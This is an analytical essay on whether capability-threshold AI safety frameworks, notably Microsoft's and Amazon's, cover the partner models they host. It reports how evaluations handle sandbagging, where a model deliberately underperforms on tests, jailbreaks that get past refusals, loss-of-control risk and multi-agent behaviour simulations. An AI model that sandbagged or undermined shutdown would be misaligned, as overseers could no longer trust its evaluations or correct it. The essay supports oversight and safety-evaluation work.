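# Whether capability-threshold safety frameworks fit platforms that distribute AI models they did not train

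## How capability-threshold frameworks work and what they assume about their author

A capability-threshold framework is a company's published policy for its most advanced AI models. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and promises to test for them. If a model reaches a stated level of such an ability, called the capability threshold, the company has to add safeguards or stop. Twelve companies had published policies of this general kind by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

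Microsoft and Amazon train their own models. As hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, they also sell access to models that other companies trained. Microsoft offers more than 1,900 models in its Foundry catalogue, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and many others. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, put Claude Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, it described the model as state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks. Anthropic trained the model and is its developer, while Amazon is a distributor that gives customers access to it. The usual framework assumes that one company trains the model, can examine it at any stage and decides whether anyone else can use it. How much of the framework a distributor can carry out depends on which of those controls it has.

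### The cycle and the control each step needs

The published policies differ in wording and strictness, but most follow a similar sequence. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes this sequence in detail. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The company first names a threat and a plausible way the model could lead to that harm. METR found that the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Signatories of the Code must also consider loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. This work requires expertise but not access to a model.

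The next step is to set a threshold. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's threshold concerned how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021. Microsoft used four grades, from low to critical. A distributor can set a threshold as well as a developer can, but forecasting is harder for it. Signatories of the Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and a company can hardly do that for a partner's models if it does not know the partner's training plans.

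Testing starts before the model is finished. Signatories run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they may define by time, development stage or the computation spent on training. At a minimum, they run a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Testing a model during training requires access to the training process, which a distributor does not get merely by agreeing to sell the finished model.

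The full assessment depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. If testers make a weak attempt, the model scores low and looks safer than it is. The Code requires them to at least match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. They can use better prompts, added tools, more computing time per answer, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

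Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question about culturing a pathogen scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. After release, a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, may draw that answer out. Testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. Signatories of the Code must give their evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards. As appropriate, they must also provide the model's activations and gradients, the internal numbers that show what the network is computing and how further training would change it. The drafters regarded at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests.

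An ordinary customer account gives a tester few ways to elicit a model's capabilities. The tester can improve prompts and connect tools through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts to the model. Reading the model's activations or retraining it freely generally requires the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. METR found a commitment on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies it reviewed, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. A platform needs the developer's cooperation to keep such a commitment for a partner model, which is one the platform offers under an agreement with the model's developer.

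If a model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests, both of which require control of the training. It can also add a classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests and outputs, or limit access to vetted customers. These measures require control of the service through which customers reach the model, which a distributor may well have. Eleven of the twelve policies also provide for protecting the weights from theft, which in practice is the job of whoever stores them.

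The company then tests the model again with the safeguards in place, and testers try to break them. The result holds only for the configuration tested. If another channel offers the same model with a different classifier, or lets customers switch a classifier off, someone has to repeat the test there and needs to know that channel's settings to do so.

The company then decides whether to proceed. A signatory of the Code may do so only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Microsoft's policy has both, while Amazon's has conditions only for deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at its highest threshold, whether or not it plans a release.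 A distributor can decline to sell a model, but it does not control the training run, and the model may still be sold elsewhere.

Signatories keep collecting evidence after release, from incident reports, user feedback and logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and they reassess the model if the evidence warrants it. This requires usage records, and a distributor that runs the service may have better access to them than the developer does.

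The Code also indicates how well a company must know a model it did not train. Signatories can shorten the assessment of a new model if it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" and they have sufficient visibility into the reference model. The Code assumes this visibility if the signatory developed the reference model. For another company's model, it does so only if the signatory has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters, which is far more than an API account provides.

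### Four ways a model reaches a cloud customer

A distributor's share of these controls depends on how it delivers the model. Four arrangements are common, and a single platform may offer several. In all four, only the developer can stop training.

The cloud company may store a partner's model weights and run the model on its own hardware. On Amazon Bedrock, customers' data stay within AWS's infrastructure, and AWS supplies a filtering tool called Guardrails. Microsoft's serverless deployment is comparable. The developer sets the licence terms and price, while Microsoft hosts the model and processes the prompts and answers. The cloud company's contract with the developer determines whether its staff may fine-tune the model or see a helpful-only version.

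Microsoft switches on content filters by default for language models it serves in this way, and the customer can switch them off. Microsoft lists hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence as the harms these filters address, but not weapons development or cyberattacks, the usual subjects of a capability threshold. A distributor can therefore have a filter in the right place and still lack the safeguard a framework would call for.

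Alternatively, the developer runs the service and the cloud company handles the billing. AWS customers can reach Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock or through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and controls the running model and its safeguards, while AWS provides the billing and login and mainly controls the customer's account. In the same announcement, AWS described Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the safety classifiers and is available to a small group of customers. A test of Fable 5's defences would reveal little about those of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is not necessarily a helpful-only model, however, because removing the classifiers does not remove refusals the model learned in training.

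The cloud company needs no special access from the developer to work with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. It can fine-tune the model, try to remove its refusals, inspect its activations and add filters. It can test the model almost as well as the developer can, though it usually lacks the training data and the versions saved during training. It has much less control over release, because customers can download the model elsewhere if the company doesn't offer it.

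The customer can also rent dedicated virtual machines to run a model from the catalogue, an option Microsoft calls managed compute. Microsoft places the weights on the machines and charges for the hours that the processors run, while a serverless customer typically pays by the amount of text. Hundreds of models from Hugging Face, a public repository of mostly open models, reach Azure customers this way. With managed compute, Microsoft's content filter is a separate service that the customer has to connect.

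| Control | Cloud company runs a partner's model | Developer runs the service, cloud company bills | Cloud company hosts open weights | Customer runs a catalogue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the weights | Cloud company | Developer | Cloud company | Customer, on the cloud company's machines |
| Version without refusals | Developer, unless it shares one | Developer, unless it shares one | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | Anyone able to fine-tune it, if the weights are open |
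| Filters around the model | Developer and cloud company, by agreement; customer for optional filters | Developer | Cloud company; customer for optional filters | Customer |
| Usage records | Usually the cloud company | Developer | Cloud company | Customer |
| Ending access | Either company | Either company | Cloud company, on its own platform only | Cloud company, through the listing or the account |

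A catalogue's labels do not always show which column applies. Microsoft, for example, lists Claude among its "partner and community" models and refers customers to Anthropic's terms for data processing, but it uses the same label for the open models from Hugging Face.

### The 2024 commitments

METR proposed these policies in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. The British and South Korean governments turned the idea into a joint pledge on 21 May 2024, when they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, signed at the outset and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

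The wording of the Seoul commitments leaves the position of distributors open. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the companies undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", which suggests that the same company develops and deploys each model. But if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pledge uses "or" instead of "and", and refers to "a model" instead of "their" models. A distributor could therefore keep the promise not to deploy by refusing to offer a partner's model, even though it has no power over the model's development.

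The text does not settle whether offering another company's model counts as deploying it, because the signatories did not define "deploy". They defined frontier AI by what a model can do, regardless of who trained it. They also allowed companies to base thresholds on safeguards and the context of deployment, which a distributor can often observe, as well as on capabilities. But they promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which means little for a company that receives a finished model. Each signatory has had to decide for itself which models its framework covers. Microsoft included a rule for when it assesses third-party models, and Amazon wrote its thresholds for "an Amazon frontier model".

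### Who owes a framework in law

Legislators have since made frameworks compulsory for some companies that train models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for their own frontier models.

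A cloud company that has never trained a model of that size does not need a framework under the Act, however many such models it sells, but it does "deploy" them as the Act defines the term. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model". Read literally, this could require a hyperscaler that has trained a large enough model of its own to publish a report when it adds a partner's model to its catalogue. The legislators probably did not intend this, since a large developer's report has to summarise assessments under its own framework.

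The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under an added provision, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The duty to file again falls on large frontier developers, although "operate" fairly describes what a cloud company does with a partner's weights. The statement's listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and do not include test results.

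In the European Union, the corresponding duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the entity that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else remains the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). This suggests that a cloud company does not become the provider by hosting a model's first release, even though such a release counts as placing the model on the market. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training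 computation.

The timing of the European duties also assumes that the provider is developing the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when no distributor has the model yet. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the Code's safety chapter applies to them only as providers. None of these regimes requires a cloud company to have a framework just because it sells access to a partner's model, so Microsoft and Amazon largely choose what to promise about testing such models.

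## Microsoft's framework: when a third-party model is assessed

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The current version contains one rule that names third-party models. Microsoft screens such a model if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computation that went into it before fine-tuning. If Microsoft sells a partner model unchanged, the framework probably requires no test, although the wording leaves some doubt.

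### From screening to a pause

Microsoft tracks five abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Three date from 2025: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct it or shut it down, and harmful manipulation, where it distorts people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. Neither has a threshold yet, because Microsoft is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

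Microsoft first screens models with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, so that it doesn't have to run the full tests on weaker ones. The screening uses benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these as precursors of the dangerous abilities. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so Microsoft has to replace benchmarks as scores rise past that level. It screens a model during and after pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after the later training stages and before deployment, and then at least every six months.

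A model that shows "frontier capabilities" receives a deeper assessment. The original version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond existing models in one of the six abilities, or better performance than the best existing models in most of the six. Under that definition, a model that only equalled its strongest competitors would not have received the deeper assessment, however dangerous those competitors were. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition, which leaves more to Microsoft's judgement.

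In the deeper assessment, testers use elicitation, including fine-tuning, to find out what the model can do in each tracked area. They also consider marginal risk, or how much the model adds to what existing tools and open-weight models offer. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical in each area, before any safeguards.

On the weapons scale, for example, a model rates medium if it gives some help to a person with a relevant doctorate who wants to develop a known threat. It rates high if it gives meaningful help to such an expert developing a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education developing a known one. It rates critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat much easier for people with little skill to develop.

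Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium. If the rating is higher, Microsoft must add safeguards and retest the model until the rating falls to medium or below. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist.

### How the scope changed

The revision altered which models enter this process and how often Microsoft repeats parts of it.

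| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked abilities | Three | Five, two of them without thresholds |
| Models screened | Models that Microsoft optimises for frontier capabilities or expects may have them; any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models in scope of frontier AI laws; models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's computation |
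| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The 2025 wording suited partner models better. Microsoft promised to screen any model that it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities", and a partner's newest flagship would fit that description. A distributor can form such an expectation from the developer's published results. But the surrounding text was about "Microsoft's most advanced models", so even then the promise may not have covered other companies' models.

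In 2026 Microsoft replaced its own expectations with the definitions in the law. For models Microsoft trains itself, this brings some smaller ones into scope, because the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. But a model that is unusually capable for its size can stay out of scope unless a regulator designates it. Microsoft acknowledged this weakness in 2025, when it called the correlation between pre-training computation and performance "imperfect".

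Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model is close to the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. LabIndex, a website about AI models, puts the model's training data at 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or about 6.3×10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, adds to this and could bring the total above 10²⁵. The total would not have mattered under the 2025 wording if Microsoft was optimising the model for frontier capabilities.

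Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Microsoft may still screen models that the new wording leaves out, but it no longer promises to do so.

### Whether an unmodified partner model triggers anything

The doubt about partner models comes from the legal trigger. Microsoft screens "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", citing the EU AI Act and the California and New York acts as examples. These laws cover the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, since they place duties on the developers. Read literally, Microsoft's wording would require it to screen every such model it offers.

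The rest of the framework suggests a narrower scope. Microsoft says in an appendix that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", where "first party" means Microsoft's own. The screening schedule starts during pre-training, when Microsoft has no access to a partner's model. The fine-tuning rule would also add little if Microsoft already had to screen every large third-party model. The more natural reading is that the framework covers a model when the law places the duties for it on Microsoft. On that reading, an unmodified partner model would be out of scope, because those duties fall on its developer.

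European law allows an exception when a developer supplies a model to Microsoft outside the EU and clearly rules out its use on the EU market, but Microsoft builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Microsoft then counts as the model's provider even though it has not changed the model. If the model had systemic risk, Microsoft would take on the provider's duties for it and would have to screen it under its own framework. The guidelines describe this case for products that contain a model, so the exception does not clearly cover a listing in the Foundry catalogue.

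Fine-tuning by customers is another gap. The rule applies when Microsoft does the fine-tuning, so a customer who retrains a partner model on Microsoft's platform does not trigger it. It may not always be clear who has modified a model. On a cloud platform, the customer may choose the training examples while Microsoft runs the training and stores the result. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when someone fine-tunes a model through an API.

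For models that have been through a deeper assessment, Microsoft lists "the ability to fine-tune the model" as a change that can call for another one. A partner model that never had a deeper assessment gets no such review.

### The one-third rule

If a developer trained a base model with 3×10²⁶ operations, Microsoft could fine-tune it with up to a third as many, 10²⁶, without having to screen the result. Training a model from scratch with that much computation would reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

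Developers often keep their training computation secret. If Microsoft does not know the figure for a third-party frontier model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations. The trigger is then a third of that, or about 3.3×10²⁴, which is thirty times lower than in the first case. If Microsoft uses 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune this base model without knowing the base figure, it has to screen the result, because the fine-tuning used about three times the trigger. Oddly, if the developer then discloses the figure, the same fine-tuning needs no screening, because it amounts to about 3% of the base computation.

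The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published seven months before Microsoft's revision, also use one third and have the same default for models with systemic risk. Microsoft does not cite the guidelines for its rule, but it mentions aligning the framework's scope with regulation in its change log, and two identical figures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

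Microsoft copied only part of the Commission's approach. The Commission lets a company use the default only if it cannot be expected to know the base figure and cannot estimate it. Microsoft refers only to computation that is "unknown", so it is unclear whether the higher trigger would apply if there were a good outside estimate. The Commission also has a lower default, a third of 10²³, for models without systemic risk, and treats fine-tuning as only one way of modifying a model. More importantly, the one-third figure in the Commission's guidelines is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Microsoft adopted the figure without that underlying test.

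The two rules also have different purposes. The Commission uses its threshold to decide when a company that modifies a model should take on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a high threshold keeps most fine-tuning free of these duties and avoids an excessive burden. The Commission can set it high because the original developer remains responsible for its own model. It also reasons that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, which implies that the effects of smaller changes are easier to foresee. Microsoft uses the same number to decide when to check for danger. Its framework does not require anyone to check fine-tuning below the threshold, and the original developer may not know what Microsoft has changed.

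In ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, Microsoft reaches the trigger when it trains on about a third as much text as the developer did. This is because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, and fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the trigger is about 10 trillion.

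Even the lower default, 3.3×10²⁴ operations, is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses. For a model with 35 billion active parameters, it is enough to train on about 16 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning that model on a billion tokens takes about 2×10²⁰ operations, some 16,000 times fewer. The Commission expected that few modifications would initially reach its threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

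Computation has advantages as a trigger because a company can calculate it before training starts, and a run that adds trillions of tokens probably will change what a model can do. But it doesn't account for what the new text contains or how capable the model already was. A small set of laboratory protocols could matter more than a trillion tokens of customer-service chat, especially if the base model is just below a dangerous level. A short run can also weaken a model's refusals without teaching it any new science.

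In its own testing, Microsoft assumes that modest fine-tuning matters, since its testers may fine-tune a model to bring out a dangerous ability. It also has a better rule for models that have had a deeper assessment, which is to assess them again after "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities", however much computation the fine-tuning took. Applying this rule to partner models would catch more than lowering the one-third figure. The screening benchmarks measure general reasoning and coding, so they could easily miss a model that has lost its refusals or gained narrow expertise in pathogens.

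### Hosted models under the Responsible AI Standard

Models outside the framework still come under Microsoft's wider programme for responsible AI. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, has requirements for AI models, platform services such as Foundry, and applications such as Copilot. Microsoft rewrote it over the past year and divided it into two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers Microsoft's own technologies. The new Deployer Chapter covers third-party applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its websites and products. Extra requirements apply in certain scenarios, and those for frontier models set the same expectations for teams as the Frontier Governance Framework.

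A third-party model on Foundry does not fit neatly into either chapter, because Microsoft did not develop it and a model is not an application. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a shorter summary, describes the Standard in terms of Microsoft's role in "developing or deploying" models, platform services and applications, which might suggest that the Standard covers third-party models Microsoft deploys. But the fuller report mentions only applications in connection with the Deployer Chapter.

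A third-party model on Foundry comes under the Developer Chapter indirectly, because Foundry is Microsoft's own platform service. The same applies when Microsoft builds a partner's model into one of its own applications. In that case, the product team assesses the application and adds safeguards suited to its use. A customer who uses the same model through Foundry to build something else does not get those safeguards, and Microsoft's review of the application reveals little about what the model could do without them.

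The Deployer Chapter would be a better guide for a distributor. Under it, Microsoft's teams study the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and monitor the application after launch. Where feasible, they work with the developer on incidents. Most of this doesn't require access to the training process. Microsoft writes that the chapter "currently" applies to third-party applications, so the company may extend it later.

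In practice, Microsoft sorts third-party models by how it sells them. In its documentation for Foundry's safety evaluations, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models sold directly by Azure, its cloud service, under its responsible AI standards. Other companies trained many of these, and Microsoft has named OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, among the suppliers. Microsoft has not evaluated the rest, including Anthropic's models and the open models from Hugging Face, and treats them as "Non-Microsoft Products". Microsoft says partner and community models make up the vast majority of the catalogue.

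This division follows the sales contract, which need not reflect how dangerous a model is. A small model sold directly by Azure gets a review, while a much more capable partner model may not. Microsoft also restricts some of the models it sells directly to customers who meet its eligibility criteria, so it can withhold a model without using the framework. Its published descriptions of its reviews do not establish whether the reviews of other companies' models include the framework's tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

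## Amazon's framework: its own Nova models and the partner models on Bedrock

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops, so Amazon has made no promise to test the partner models it sells through Bedrock. But it has published evaluations of two of its Nova models in enough detail to work out which tests a distributor could run on a partner's model.

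### Three thresholds and who decides

Amazon tracks three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; and the automation of AI research. It sets a single threshold for each, whereas Microsoft grades each risk on four levels.

A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The instruction must also provide material uplift, meaning it adds substantially to what the person could do with internet search and other public sources. A model that helps only trained chemists, or gives novices advice that often fails in practice, stays below the threshold.

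A model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations, enough help to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. It crosses the AI research threshold only if it can fully replace human researchers at every stage of building and releasing models that pose severe risks.

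Amazon promises to run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do in each area, and a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections around the model are adequate. It tests its models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could make them more capable.

If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model. Senior leaders review and approve the safeguards, then decide whether to launch the model, and no outside body has a vote. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon does not release the model until it has better ones.

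This rule applies only to deployment, so Amazon can keep training the model and using it internally. That matters most for the third threshold, because a model that can automate AI research could do so inside the company before any customer has access to it.

### The limit to Amazon's own models

Amazon's framework states that "Frontier models developed by Amazon will be subject to maximal capability evaluations". Its main text sets no computing threshold or benchmark score for counting a model as a frontier model. It also has no equivalent of Microsoft's one-third rule, so it is unclear whether a partner's model that Amazon had heavily fine-tuned would count as "developed by Amazon".

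Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. No revised version appears to be public, and Amazon's January 2026 evaluation of a Nova model still cites the 2025 text.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the closest the company has come to a statement on third-party models. It describes Amazon as "both a developer and deployer of AI" but limits its scope to Nova. The report also describes how Bedrock handles data. As of November 2025, Bedrock did not store or review customers' prompts and the models' answers, or share them with the partners whose models it offered. Amazon could still run automatic filters on each request as it passed through. But if it kept no record, neither Amazon nor the partner could search past conversations for a pattern of misuse.

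In September 2026 Amazon told Reuters that AI labs should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). That places the duty on the labs, but Amazon has tested at least one partner model, Claude Fable 5, and its chief executive took concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models to US officials, as St Louis Star's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reported.

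### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon (2025) published its technical report on Nova Premier, then its most capable multimodal model, on 30 April 2025. Amazon's safety evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), followed about ten weeks later. It concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

For weapons, the team started with automated benchmarks. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Amazon later repeated these tests for a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite, and added the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical problems from virology laboratories. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*,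 give these scores for the three models:

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Premier improved on its predecessor, Nova Pro, mainly in laboratory procedures. On the virology test, it beat the expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% even with internet access. Amazon's threshold depends on what a non-expert can achieve with a model's help, so a benchmark score like this is not enough to determine whether a model has crossed it.

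Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 questions to Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer without seeing the others' scores. Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused, a miss rate of 61%. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

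Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Nemesys called the study limited and exploratory. Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods, but for Premier it reported no trial comparing people with and without the model. The expert questions also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

On cyberattacks, Premier answered more knowledge questions correctly than Nova Pro but did not solve more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Amazon's own security staff also tried to use Premier to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged it below the threshold, citing its refusals and content filters. Amazon does not name an outside assessor for this area.

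Amazon tested the model's ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks such as repairing a damaged language model. METR reviewed full transcripts of six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal while other models graded their behaviour. The graders flagged behaviour in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro, but Amazon reviewed it and judged that none of it crossed a threshold.

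METR agreed that Premier was below the threshold and thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change this. But it noticed that content filters had been active during the simulations and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. Amazon had run these tests with safeguards on even though it had full control of the model and had promised to look for its maximum ability.

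### The uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next evaluation assessed weapons risks much better. Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below the overall threshold. But the study also found a meaningful gain in planning radiological attacks, and Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study. The researchers recruited people with a little relevant education. In the chemical part, for example, participants had taken at least one college course but had not finished a chemistry degree. One group wrote an attack plan using only public tools and revised it the next day with the model. A second group used only public tools, and a third had the model from the start. Experts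 then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Comparing first-day plans written with and without the model shows how much it helps someone start from nothing, and comparing the first group's two versions shows how much it improves an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra day.

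Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although some plans in other areas received ratings equivalent to expert instruction. The framework is ambiguous about whether one of the four weapon types is enough to meet its threshold, though the wording "a CBRN weapon" suggests that it is. If so, the radiological result meets the condition of material uplift, and the verdict depends on whether the model's instruction was also expert-level and whether the results were reliable. Amazon published an overall verdict without explaining how it combined the results for the four types.

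### Amazon's models and its partners' models

The Premier evaluation compares the model only with Nova Pro, so it does not directly measure how Premier compared with the partner models then on Bedrock. Amazon's later admissions suggest that Premier was behind. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). AWS scheduled Premier for retirement on 14 September 2026, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

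Amazon released its newest model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and open weights, and Amazon built it for software engineering and long tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores that put Ergo close to the best closed models on some coding tests and far behind on harder ones. Ergo scored 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 75.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 21.3 to Claude's 70.2 on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, and 20.5 to Claude's 72.6 on Amazon's own test of very long tasks.

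Ergo also trails the best open models on some measures. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives it 38 points on its index and gives the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 (KIberblick, *Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Amazon also sells Chinese models through AWS (Herrera, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, 2026).

None of these benchmarks measures how much a model helps with weapons, so they do not rank the models by danger. But general ability is the best published guide to danger, and by that measure Amazon has promised to test the weaker models it offers but has made no such promise for the strongest. Those models' developers may test them under their own frameworks, which is part of the argument over whether distributors should test them too.

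### Which tests a distributor could run

An ordinary customer uses a model with its safeguards on. With Nova, one filter checks the prompt and another checks the model's answer before the customer sees it. A distributor that runs a partner's weights can switch off its own filters for a test, but it still needs the developer's helpful-only version to avoid the refusals trained into the model.

| Test in Amazon's evaluations | What ordinary access can establish | What a measure of full ability also needs |
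|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | A usable score, if the model refuses few questions | Safeguards off; the developer's knowledge of the training data |
| Laboratory and virology problems | A minimum level of ability | Safeguards off |
| Experts' questions about weapons | What a customer can obtain now | Safeguards off |
| Uplift study | Whether the model as sold helps non-experts | Safeguards off |
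| Hacking challenges, malware and flaw-finding | Which attacks get past the safeguards | Safeguards off |
| RE-Bench | Most of the result | The developer's information about elicitation |
| Multi-agent simulations | Behaviour with filters on | Safeguards off |
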